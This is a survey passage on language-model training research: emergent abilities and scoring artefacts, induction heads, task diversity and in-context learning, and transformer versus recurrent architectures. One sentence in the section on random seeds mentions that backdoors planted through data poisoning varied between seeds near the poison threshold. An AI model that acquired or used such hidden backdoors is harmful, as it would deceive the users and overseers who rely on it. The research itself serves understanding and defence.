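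Strict filtering is still sensible for a small model trained on English, since trillions of good tokens are available and repeating them a few times does little harm. Many other languages have far less text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Developers in those languages already have more computation than text, so they have the most to gain from loosening their filters. Mohri and colleagues measured only how well models predicted English, so this still needs testing in other languages.

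## Whether capabilities appear suddenly

Developers who choose training data by running trials on small models, as the Olmo 3 team did, rely on those models to show a little of what large ones will do. If an ability is entirely absent below some size, a change to the data could add it to a large model or remove it without affecting the results of the small trials.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It called them emergent and stressed that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters, where they rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models didn't rise until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters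 or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Whether a model has an ability depends on more than its size. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, each more than twice as large, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data may have helped, since it included more code and more languages than LaMDA's. But the models also differed in design, and testing every difference separately would have cost too much.

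### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. A common method gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer takes L steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability

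p^L

The table shows the result for a task with 50 steps.

| Success rate per step | Average number of failed steps | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising the probability of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.99 is an improvement of only a tenth, but it can make success on a long task more than 100 times as likely. When each step is one token, the loss on that token is −log p, where p is the probability of getting it right, so an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability exp(−L × loss). A loss that falls smoothly as models grow can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

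Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, because a model gets credit only when it gives the right option the highest probability. A model that raises the right option's probability from 10% to 30% still gets no credit if another option has 40%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether capabilities appear suddenly, using four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The sudden jumps in accuracy disappeared when they instead counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting. By using more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. A small test can miss this, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time will, more often than not, get nothing right on 100 questions.

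In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities. That figure is less informative without the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those methods. But when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave each option, its sudden jumps in performance also disappeared.

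Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact scoring might hide gradual gains. On six of their tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even among models that scored close to chance. But they argued that this improvement does not predict the model size at which the score will rise.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure how useful a model is to its user. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer system fails if its last step does. In such cases, the model's usefulness does jump, even though the underlying improvement is gradual. But a developer who tracks the success rate of single steps has a better chance of predicting the jump.

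### Jumps that remain under graded scores

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of language models suddenly gaining abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out sudden gains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a case that their explanation doesn't cover. The researchers tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, at many points in training. They measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. Two of these measures give credit for partial progress, so the threshold did not come from the scoring.

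A model can learn individual skills suddenly even while its overall loss falls smoothly. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a theory in which models learn many such skills abruptly, common ones first and rare ones later, and the separate drops add up to a smooth curve. They also report that researchers grouped training examples by how their losses changed over time and found concepts that a model had learned abruptly, with no visible effect on the total loss.

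Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should judge emergence by what happens inside the network rather than by test scores. They would count an ability as emergent if researchers can find a compact mechanism that explains it, and if changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. Researchers have not yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

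### Induction heads

The best-studied mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which helps a model copy patterns from its input. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

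This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the previous token to each token, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the second head, called the induction head, attends to the token marked as following "cat", which is "sat", and copies it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

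*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers at many points in training. In-context learning is a model's use of material in the prompt without any change to its weights. The paper measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In every model with at least two layers, this measure improved sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump. Since the measure is a difference between two losses, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the change.

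The team tested whether the heads caused the improvement by altering the network so that a single layer could do what both heads do. One-layer models, which normally never improve in this way, then did, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and later work found that a different kind of head contributes more when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

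These results concern sudden change during one training run, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Induction heads form early in both small and large models, so they are not evidence that size itself causes abilities to appear suddenly.

The parts of the mechanism may also develop more gradually than the behaviour they produce. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers whose loss suddenly fell to almost zero as induction heads formed. Barez and colleagues note that, in controlled settings like this, many heads gradually learn to copy, and their combined effect produces the sharp drop. Something similar happens when a network shifts from memorising its training examples to generalising from them.

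### Predicting when induction heads form

In November 2025 researchers at Georgetown University showed that the training set-up largely determines when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters and added published checkpoints of models with up to 7 billion. If B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage, the heads begin to form after about

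U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages, it gives about 780 steps but 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads forward in steps and delay them in tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's precision, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so B and C appear in both the predicted and observed numbers. However, the timing was consistent when the team repeated six of the set-ups with three random seeds each.

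The data determines whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurs (frequency) and how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as before (reliability). Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.9, but not when the values were reversed, even though both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. Looking back at a token's earlier occurrence helps a model little if that occurrence poorly predicts what comes next.

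Near the boundary, other features of the text also affected whether heads formed. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the text had a few very common words and many rare ones, as human languages do, and its words fell into categories with similar uses. With ordinary web text, they didn't form when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when the team kept mostly passages without repeated pairs. Having more passages with repeats made the heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they appeared.

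A developer could use these results to predict how changing batch size or repetition would affect induction heads. No comparable formula exists for most abilities, and this one took years of research into what induction heads do. Forming the heads earlier is not always better, since the final loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first published in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the training run at each size many times, using the same data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

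In one task, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. Researchers varied the models from 1 to 12 layers, or from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and trained each size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and another of runs that mostly failed. As model size increased, performance could rise smoothly or jump suddenly, depending on the seed.

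The average score at a given size is

average = s × (mean score of successes) + (1 − s) × (mean score of failures)

where s is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. As s rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average goes from 39% to 56%, but the most common result leaps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see that leap and conclude that the larger size made the skill possible. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded as soon as models had three layers or two heads per layer, and the share of successes then mostly rose gradually. The most common result jumped only at a larger size.

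The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues instead measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, they also found that as networks of some sizes became wider, the average score fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Changing the data can shift the odds in the same way. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced their final layers with random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With the smaller model, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

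| MMLU share of the data | 0.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |

At a 10% share, every run of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. Guessing gives 25%, so the two clusters mainly reflect whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, and the experiment provides less evidence about knowledge of the subjects. Replacing the final layers also only approximates training a model from scratch many times, though it takes less compute.

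The last task was turning statements into questions. A model should move the main clause's auxiliary verb, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in training fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour the correct one. When 10% of those other sentences did so, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Some of the 80 runs still scored 0%, and a few did so even when the share was 100%. When it was 90%, scores for three-layer models clustered around 70%, while six-layer models mostly scored 100% and sometimes 0%.

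A developer who compares two datasets with one run each could therefore mistake luck for an effect of the data. The backdoors planted in earlier experiments also varied between seeds, most of all near the amount of poison at which they began to work. Not every ability varies this much. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the loss on the training data formed a single smooth cluster. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally appear at similar stages across seeds, with occasional runs that differ substantially. But nobody trains the largest models 80 times, so it is unclear how often their abilities depend on chance.

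### Predicting scores from data and design

Researchers can look for regularities across many finished models without knowing how an ability forms, as Liu and colleagues did with their 92 open models. The table gives the average prediction error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting. The first column of errors comes from always guessing the median score.

| Test | Median guess | Size and tokens | With data and design | Reduction from adding data and design |
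|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Model size and the number of training tokens accounted for most of the differences in performance, especially on MMLU. After those, the make-up of the data mattered more than the details of model design. The share of code in the training data was one of the most informative factors. Models trained on more code were better at programming, but above roughly 20 to 25% code they did worse on language tests. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% as a compromise.

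They checked this by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. About 8% code was best for language alone, and 15 to 25% again balanced the two. A second prediction, that more web text makes models less truthful, held only partly, since by one measure a model trained on 50% web text was slightly more truthful than one trained on 30%.

These predictions work only within the range of the models studied, so they can't be extended to larger models, and few of the 92 had more than 50 billion parameters. Many developers also don't publish their training data, so the team had to estimate some of it from text that the models generated freely. The average error of seven points on programming is small enough to help choose a data mixture but too large to rule out an unwanted skill.

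Barez and colleagues describe a method for predicting abilities further in advance. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Researchers measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Signs inside the network might give earlier warning, since some mechanisms form before the behaviour they support. But in nearly all such cases, researchers knew what to look for only because they had already studied the finished model.

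## How varied training tasks produce general abilities

Models form induction heads when their training text often repeats itself, but repetition alone does not prepare them for new tasks. A model can answer a question by recalling something stored in its parameters or by working out the answer from examples in the prompt. Recall works only for what was in the training data. In experiments with small transformers, the variety of that data strongly influences which of these two methods a model learns.

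### Bursts, rare items and changing meanings

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Their dataset has 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A sequence showed eight labelled images and then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. In some sequences, which the team called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could also find its label earlier in the sequence.

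Two tests distinguished between using the context and recalling training data. In the first, the characters were absent from training and had random labels, so the model could identify the right label only from the context. In the second, the ninth character did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on memory.

In-context learning improved when more of the training sequences were bursty. It also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, and again when the team rotated and flipped the images to make 12,800 classes. Letting a character have different labels in different sequences helped too. So did more variation among the drawings of one character, which surprised the team because it makes the task harder. The extra difficulty hindered memorising more than learning from context. Human language has similar features. A surname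 may be rare overall but occur ten times in one article, and "bank" means different things in different texts.

Changes that strengthened in-context learning generally weakened memorising. Chan and colleagues found both in one model only when some characters were much more common than others. They made the probability of the character with frequency rank x proportional to

1/x^α

When α was 0, all characters were equally common and the model relied on context. When α was 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the model memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of occurrences when α is 1, compared with less than 0.1% when α is 0. With an α of 1, the model therefore had plenty of practice on a few characters and very little on most others. The best value of α may differ in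 other set-ups.

The network's design mattered as well. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on the same data as the transformer, with the same number of layers and parameters. Neither did better than chance at in-context learning under any of the many training settings they tried. Both were also worse than the transformer at memorising, so a stronger tendency to memorise cannot explain the failure. But transformers also failed when they were trained on unsuitable data.

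### Two ideal predictors

In the character experiment, nobody could calculate the best possible answer. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a simpler problem for which this is possible. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of a random list x and the result

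y = w · x + noise

and predicts the result for the next x. The team drew K different tasks before training, trained the model only on those, and then tested it on new ones. Raising K makes the training data more diverse.

Two strategies are ideal in different circumstances. The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the K training tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

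ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_K w_K, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and a training task has a large weight if it fits the examples well. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The general predictor, called ridge regression, ignores them and fits the examples directly, with a slight pull towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

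X contains the example inputs, y contains their results, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best predictor when new tasks come from the whole bell-shaped distribution that the training tasks were drawn from.

A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose that σ² is 0.25 and that training covered only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1.

| Examples in the prompt | True slope | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
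|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task: x = 1, y = 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| New task: x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

On the familiar task, the memorising predictor only has to distinguish between two memorised slopes, so the noise in the example hardly affects it. On the new task, it chooses 1, the closer of those two slopes, and more examples would only strengthen that choice. Ridge regression's estimate gets closer to 2 with every example.

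### The switch between strategies

Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor. Transformers trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression, and this shift happened at far fewer tasks than the memorising predictor needed to do well on new ones.

To find where the switch happened, the team trained on more sequences while keeping the tasks the same. The extra data made the model's predictions more like the memorising predictor's when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and more like ridge regression's when there were more than about 33,000. More data of the same kind can therefore make a model more or less general, depending on how many tasks the data covers.

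The second result is odd because the memorising predictor always has the lower training loss. Above the threshold, the model learns a solution that does worse on its training objective but better on new tasks, so something in its inductive bias must favour that solution. Imprecise memory is not enough to explain this, because the transformer still did better on new tasks when the team blurred the memorising predictor's stored tasks by the amount that worked best.

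The number of tasks needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 16,000 at 8 dimensions to 33,000 at 16 and 66,000 at 32, whereas the number needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially. Making a small model wider or deeper raised the number of tasks needed. A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it but made the model less accurate.

### General solutions that fade

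In June 2025 Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that a model's choice of strategy balances fit against complexity. In simplified form, each strategy has a cost,

cost = amount of training × average loss + complexity

and the one with the lower cost dominates. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but its complexity grows with the number of tasks to store. The general solution fits them slightly less well and is equally complex however many tasks there are.

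Suppose memorising K tasks adds K units of complexity and lowers the loss by g for each unit of training. The total reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity once the amount of training exceeds K/g. With 100 tasks and a g of 0.1, memorising becomes the better strategy after 1,000 units of training. As tasks are added, g gets smaller. If g is 0.08 for 200 tasks, the switch to memorising happens after 2,500 units, so doubling the number of tasks means it takes 2.5 times as much training.

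Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Their full formula treats a model as a blend of the two predictors, with three fitted constants. Without access to the transformers' parameters, it predicted their outputs almost perfectly in three settings (regression, classification, and guessing the mix of balls in an urn), including under conditions they had not used for fitting.

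The formula also accounts for an earlier finding that in-context learning can appear and then fade as training continues. Chan and colleagues saw it decline in some runs while memorising improved. Below the threshold, the models of Raventós and colleagues first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. According to the formula, models use the simpler strategy early on because the better fit of memorising outweighs its complexity only after long training.

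Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the network for the strategies it uses. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, which are processes that move between states (ten in this study) with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A model can predict the next state by counting how often each state has occurred or, more accurately, by counting which state follows which. In the sequence A B A B A, the first method predicts another A, while the second predicts B because B has followed A every time. A model can also use either kind of count to identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence, and then recall that chain's probabilities. This makes four strategies, two general and two memorising.

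The better general strategy uses an induction head. In the better memorising strategy, the model averages information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence into one vector that identifies the chain. A later layer turns this vector into the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another chain, the model made the predictions that suited the first chain.

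They found two thresholds. The first, at about 94 chains, depends on whether an induction head forms before the network memorises the chains. The head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer as chains are added, so above 94 chains the head forms first. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others never did. Slowing the head's formation roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold.

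The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to come from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, a model generalises for a while and then memorises, because memorising eventually gives a lower loss. Above 7,000, it cannot store enough chains for memorising to give a lower loss, so the general solution should last. This figure is an extrapolation from how much longer the general solution lasted as chains were added, and a second method gave about 5,000.

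If capacity sets the upper threshold, a larger model needs more varied data to keep a general solution. Consistent with this, Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold in larger versions of their small model. Making a model larger without making its data more varied could therefore make it rely more on memory, although neither team tested this in a language model.

### How different the tasks are

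K is the same for a thousand nearly identical tasks as for a thousand very different ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured diversity by how widely the tasks are spread. They again used regression, now in ten dimensions. Each task was a direction from the centre of a sphere to its surface, and training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A cap with a half-angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and one with a half-angle of 180° covers all of it.

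When the half-angle was less than about 120°, models did well within the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole. Adding noise to the examples raised this threshold to about 135°. Changing the number of dimensions or layers made no difference. By comparison, an ideal predictor that assumed every task came from the cap could never give an answer outside it.

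The models filled only a small gap in their training data, because a 120° cap covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and, by direct calculation, about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models with different combinations of spread and number of tasks. Models trained on too few tasks did badly even within the cap. Those trained on more tasks from a narrow cap could solve new tasks only within it. Solving tasks everywhere required both many tasks and a wide spread. Narrow training did help when the prompt contained few examples, because the specialised models were then more accurate on their own kind of task than ordinary least squares, a standard general method.

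Variety can also speed up learning. Models often make no visible progress at in-context learning for a long time and then improve abruptly. Kim and colleagues found that training on several kinds of function together shortens this plateau, even though there is more to learn. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation, using a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention. They consider two groups of tasks that share some, but not all, of the directions along which they vary. The shared directions appear in both groups, so the model gets twice as strong a signal for them and learns them first. Learning them increases a scaling factor that all directions use, and the model then learns the remaining ones quickly.

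Let κ be the share of each group's directions that the other group also has. Compared with training on a single group that covers all the same directions evenly, the main part of the plateau lasts about

(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

times as long. The ratio is 1 when the groups have nothing in common or are identical. It is lowest, at 0.83, when κ is about 0.17, so in this model variety shortens the main part of the plateau by at most 17%. Part of the derivation is an approximation.

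The same network can solve any new task that combines directions from its training tasks, but it fails on tasks that point in a direction the training tasks never used. This cannot fully explain the 120° threshold, because the tasks in even a very narrow cap together span all ten dimensions.

### New sentence structures

Language offers a more realistic test. People can understand a sentence with an unfamiliar structure if they know its parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. Earlier studies had concluded that transformers could use a familiar word in a new position but struggled to do the same with a familiar phrase structure. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo argued in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (September 2026) that the difference came from the test data. One popular test, COGS, has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase.

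In COGS, a model translates English sentences into a logical notation. In one part of the test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the model must then handle them as subjects. Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never this kind as a subject. The table shows average accuracy over 12 random seeds, and each row keeps the additions from the rows above.

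| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original sentences | 2.1% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4% |

The additions also made the dataset 60% larger, so the team tried adding the same amount of text with the original structures and new words. Accuracy stayed at about 2%. Verb tenses were another check because they add variety but no new noun phrases. The small gain in that row is well within the variation between seeds. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the relative-clause row. Since the team made the additions in one fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would help alone.

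Moisio and colleagues attribute the gains to what the model can infer about categories. When several kinds of noun phrase appear as both subjects and objects, the model has evidence that noun phrases in general are interchangeable, but a single kind appearing in both positions provides little basis for extending the pattern to others.

They tested this more systematically with SCAN, in which a model turns commands such as "look opposite left twice" into sequences of actions. They made 120 training sets of nearly equal size that varied in the number of verbs, verb-phrase patterns and sentence patterns, then trained models of about a million parameters on each set with 14 seeds. Accuracy on a new item rose from 0 to 3% with little variety of the relevant kind to 60 to 90% with the most variety. It rose about as much for new structures as for new words.

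Increasing the variety of verb-phrase patterns had mixed effects. When the training data had only 10 extra verbs, adding 90 patterns raised accuracy on a new verb from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%. The datasets were all about the same size, so every new pattern left fewer examples of each existing one.

### Kinds of problem absent from training

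The new tasks in most of these experiments still closely resemble the old ones, since both are linear functions or both are noun phrases. In March 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* what happens when the kind of problem is new. They trained one small transformer on five families of wave-shaped functions, and a second model on four of those families plus weighted sums of two of them. Both models trained on the same amount of data.

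The two models did about equally well on the individual functions. On weighted sums, after 21 to 30 examples in the prompt, the first model's average squared error was 0.056 and the second's was 0.0019, about 30 times lower. Most of the test sums combined functions that the second model had not seen combined in training. Training on one kind of sum was enough for it to learn many others from examples in the prompt, while even dozens of examples did not much help the first model, which was trained without sums.

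Pretraining on a large body of text did not remove this limit. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 on functions and then asked it to learn from examples what happens when one function is applied to the result of another. The model failed unless the fine-tuning data included some problems of this kind.

Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers also failed when the inputs came from a different distribution than the training inputs, or when the test tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks. The theory of Kwon and colleagues predicts the second failure.

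### Evidence from larger models

Zhang and colleagues also tested more practical skills. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2 to call software tools, one only on requests that needed a single tool and the other on the same number of requests that needed several. The table shows both versions' accuracy on requests that needed several tools, in combinations that appeared in neither training set.

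| Fine-tuning data | No examples in the prompt | 16 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single-tool requests | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| Multi-tool requests | 29.0% | 32.0% |

The second version scored about five points higher than the first even without examples in the prompt. Adding examples raised the second version's score by 3.0 points and the first's by 2.2, so most of the second version's advantage did not come from better in-context learning.

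For translation, the team trained models from scratch with the design of Qwen2-1.5B. Including sentences that mixed German and English in the training data helped with other translations from mixed sentences. But on ordinary German-to-English translation, the model trained on mixed sentences scored 23.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while the model trained specifically for that task scored 25.9. More varied data therefore made the model more flexible but somewhat worse at a single familiar task.

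These results support the claim that varied data makes models more general, but they do not show whether a large language model has a diversity threshold or where it would be. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, let alone count them. A 2022 study of language models by Shin and colleagues, cited by Moisio and colleagues, found that the source of the training text, and not only its amount, can determine whether in-context learning appears.

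It is also unclear whether in-context learning fades in large models. Commercial developers train for much longer than the compute-optimal amount, which would favour memorising in the small experiments. But their text is far more varied than a few thousand Markov chains, which would favour the general solution. A model could well be above the threshold for common kinds of problem and below it for rare ones. If so, a developer who wants a model to handle unfamiliar problems in a rare field should look for new kinds of example rather than more of the same, and check that strict quality filters have not removed variety from the data.

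This is difficult to test directly in large models. A researcher can keep weighted sums out of a small model's training data and then check whether the model can learn them, but a web-sized collection probably contains at least a few examples of almost every common kind of problem. A single kind of sum was enough to help the small transformer with many others, so a large model's success on an apparently new problem may depend on a handful of similar examples that nobody knew were in its training data.

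## What the architecture contributes

In experiments by Chan and colleagues, transformers learned to use examples in the prompt, but recurrent networks trained on the same data did not. The two designs store earlier input in different forms, which affects the tasks each learns easily. It is less clear how much of this difference remains after training on very large amounts of text.

### Stored tokens and compressed states

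For every token, an attention head in a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. When the model processes token t, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

outputₜ = Σ aₜₛvₛ, with aₜₛ proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ)

If one key matches far better than the others, nearly all the weight goes to that key's token, even if it is thousands of tokens back. The model therefore has to store keys and values for the whole text, so its memory use grows with the text's length.

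A recurrent network keeps only a state of fixed size, which it updates after each token:

sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), prediction = r(sₜ)

State space models, such as Mamba, are recent networks of this kind whose update rule is simple enough that they can process many tokens at once during training. They also save a lot of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer stores 485 times as much as the recurrent layer they used.

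### Copying from a fixed state

The saving has a price, which Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive for the task of reading a random string and writing it out again. A recurrent model starts writing only after it has read the whole string, so its output depends entirely on its state at that point. If the state can take M different values, the model can write at most M different strings. There are D^L equally likely strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so

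P(correct copy) ≤ M / D^L

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so this state can hold about 2,050 of them. Every token beyond that divides the best possible success rate by 50,000. Ordinary text is more predictable, so more of it fits, but the amount is still limited.

A transformer can copy a string by searching the original for the last few tokens it wrote, then writing the token that follows them. This extends what an induction head does from matching one token to matching several. It can fail when the same few tokens occur more than once in the string, but matching a longer run of tokens makes that less likely.

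Recurrent models can also have trouble with strings that would easily fit in their state. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy up to 300 random letters, which is only about 1,400 bits, the best recurrent model needed a hundred times as many examples as the transformers. Among models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, the recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the transformers' declined gradually.

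The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Given a phone book in the prompt, Pythia transformers were much better at finding a person's number than Mamba models of similar size, although the Mamba models were better at predicting text.

### How different designs look things up

Associative recall is a simpler lookup test. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", the model reads "C" and should answer "3". In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on prompts with 32 such pairs. The attention model reached 100% accuracy. Based, which combines a simplified form of attention with short convolutions, reached 99%, and Mamba reached 91%, while three other designs mostly failed.

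To see how the models did it, the team changed the relevant letter in the prompt, which made the models fail, and then put back the original internal activity at one position at a time. In the attention model, putting it back at the "3" restored the right answer, so the model had already stored "C" together with "3", as induction heads do. In Mamba, only putting it back at the final "C" worked, which suggested that Mamba made the connection and looked up the answer in a single layer.

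In Mamba, a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, connected the letter and number. The state space part did only the lookup. Mamba failed completely without the convolution, but one covering just two tokens was enough.

Arora and colleagues then made the connections depend on structure rather than on adjacent tokens. An example in English is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the distance between the name and the food could vary. On artificial text of this kind, Mamba did at least as well as every other design. It scored 93% even without the convolution, by learning a two-layer method like the attention model's. Failing one lookup test may therefore be weak evidence about a design's lookup ability in general.

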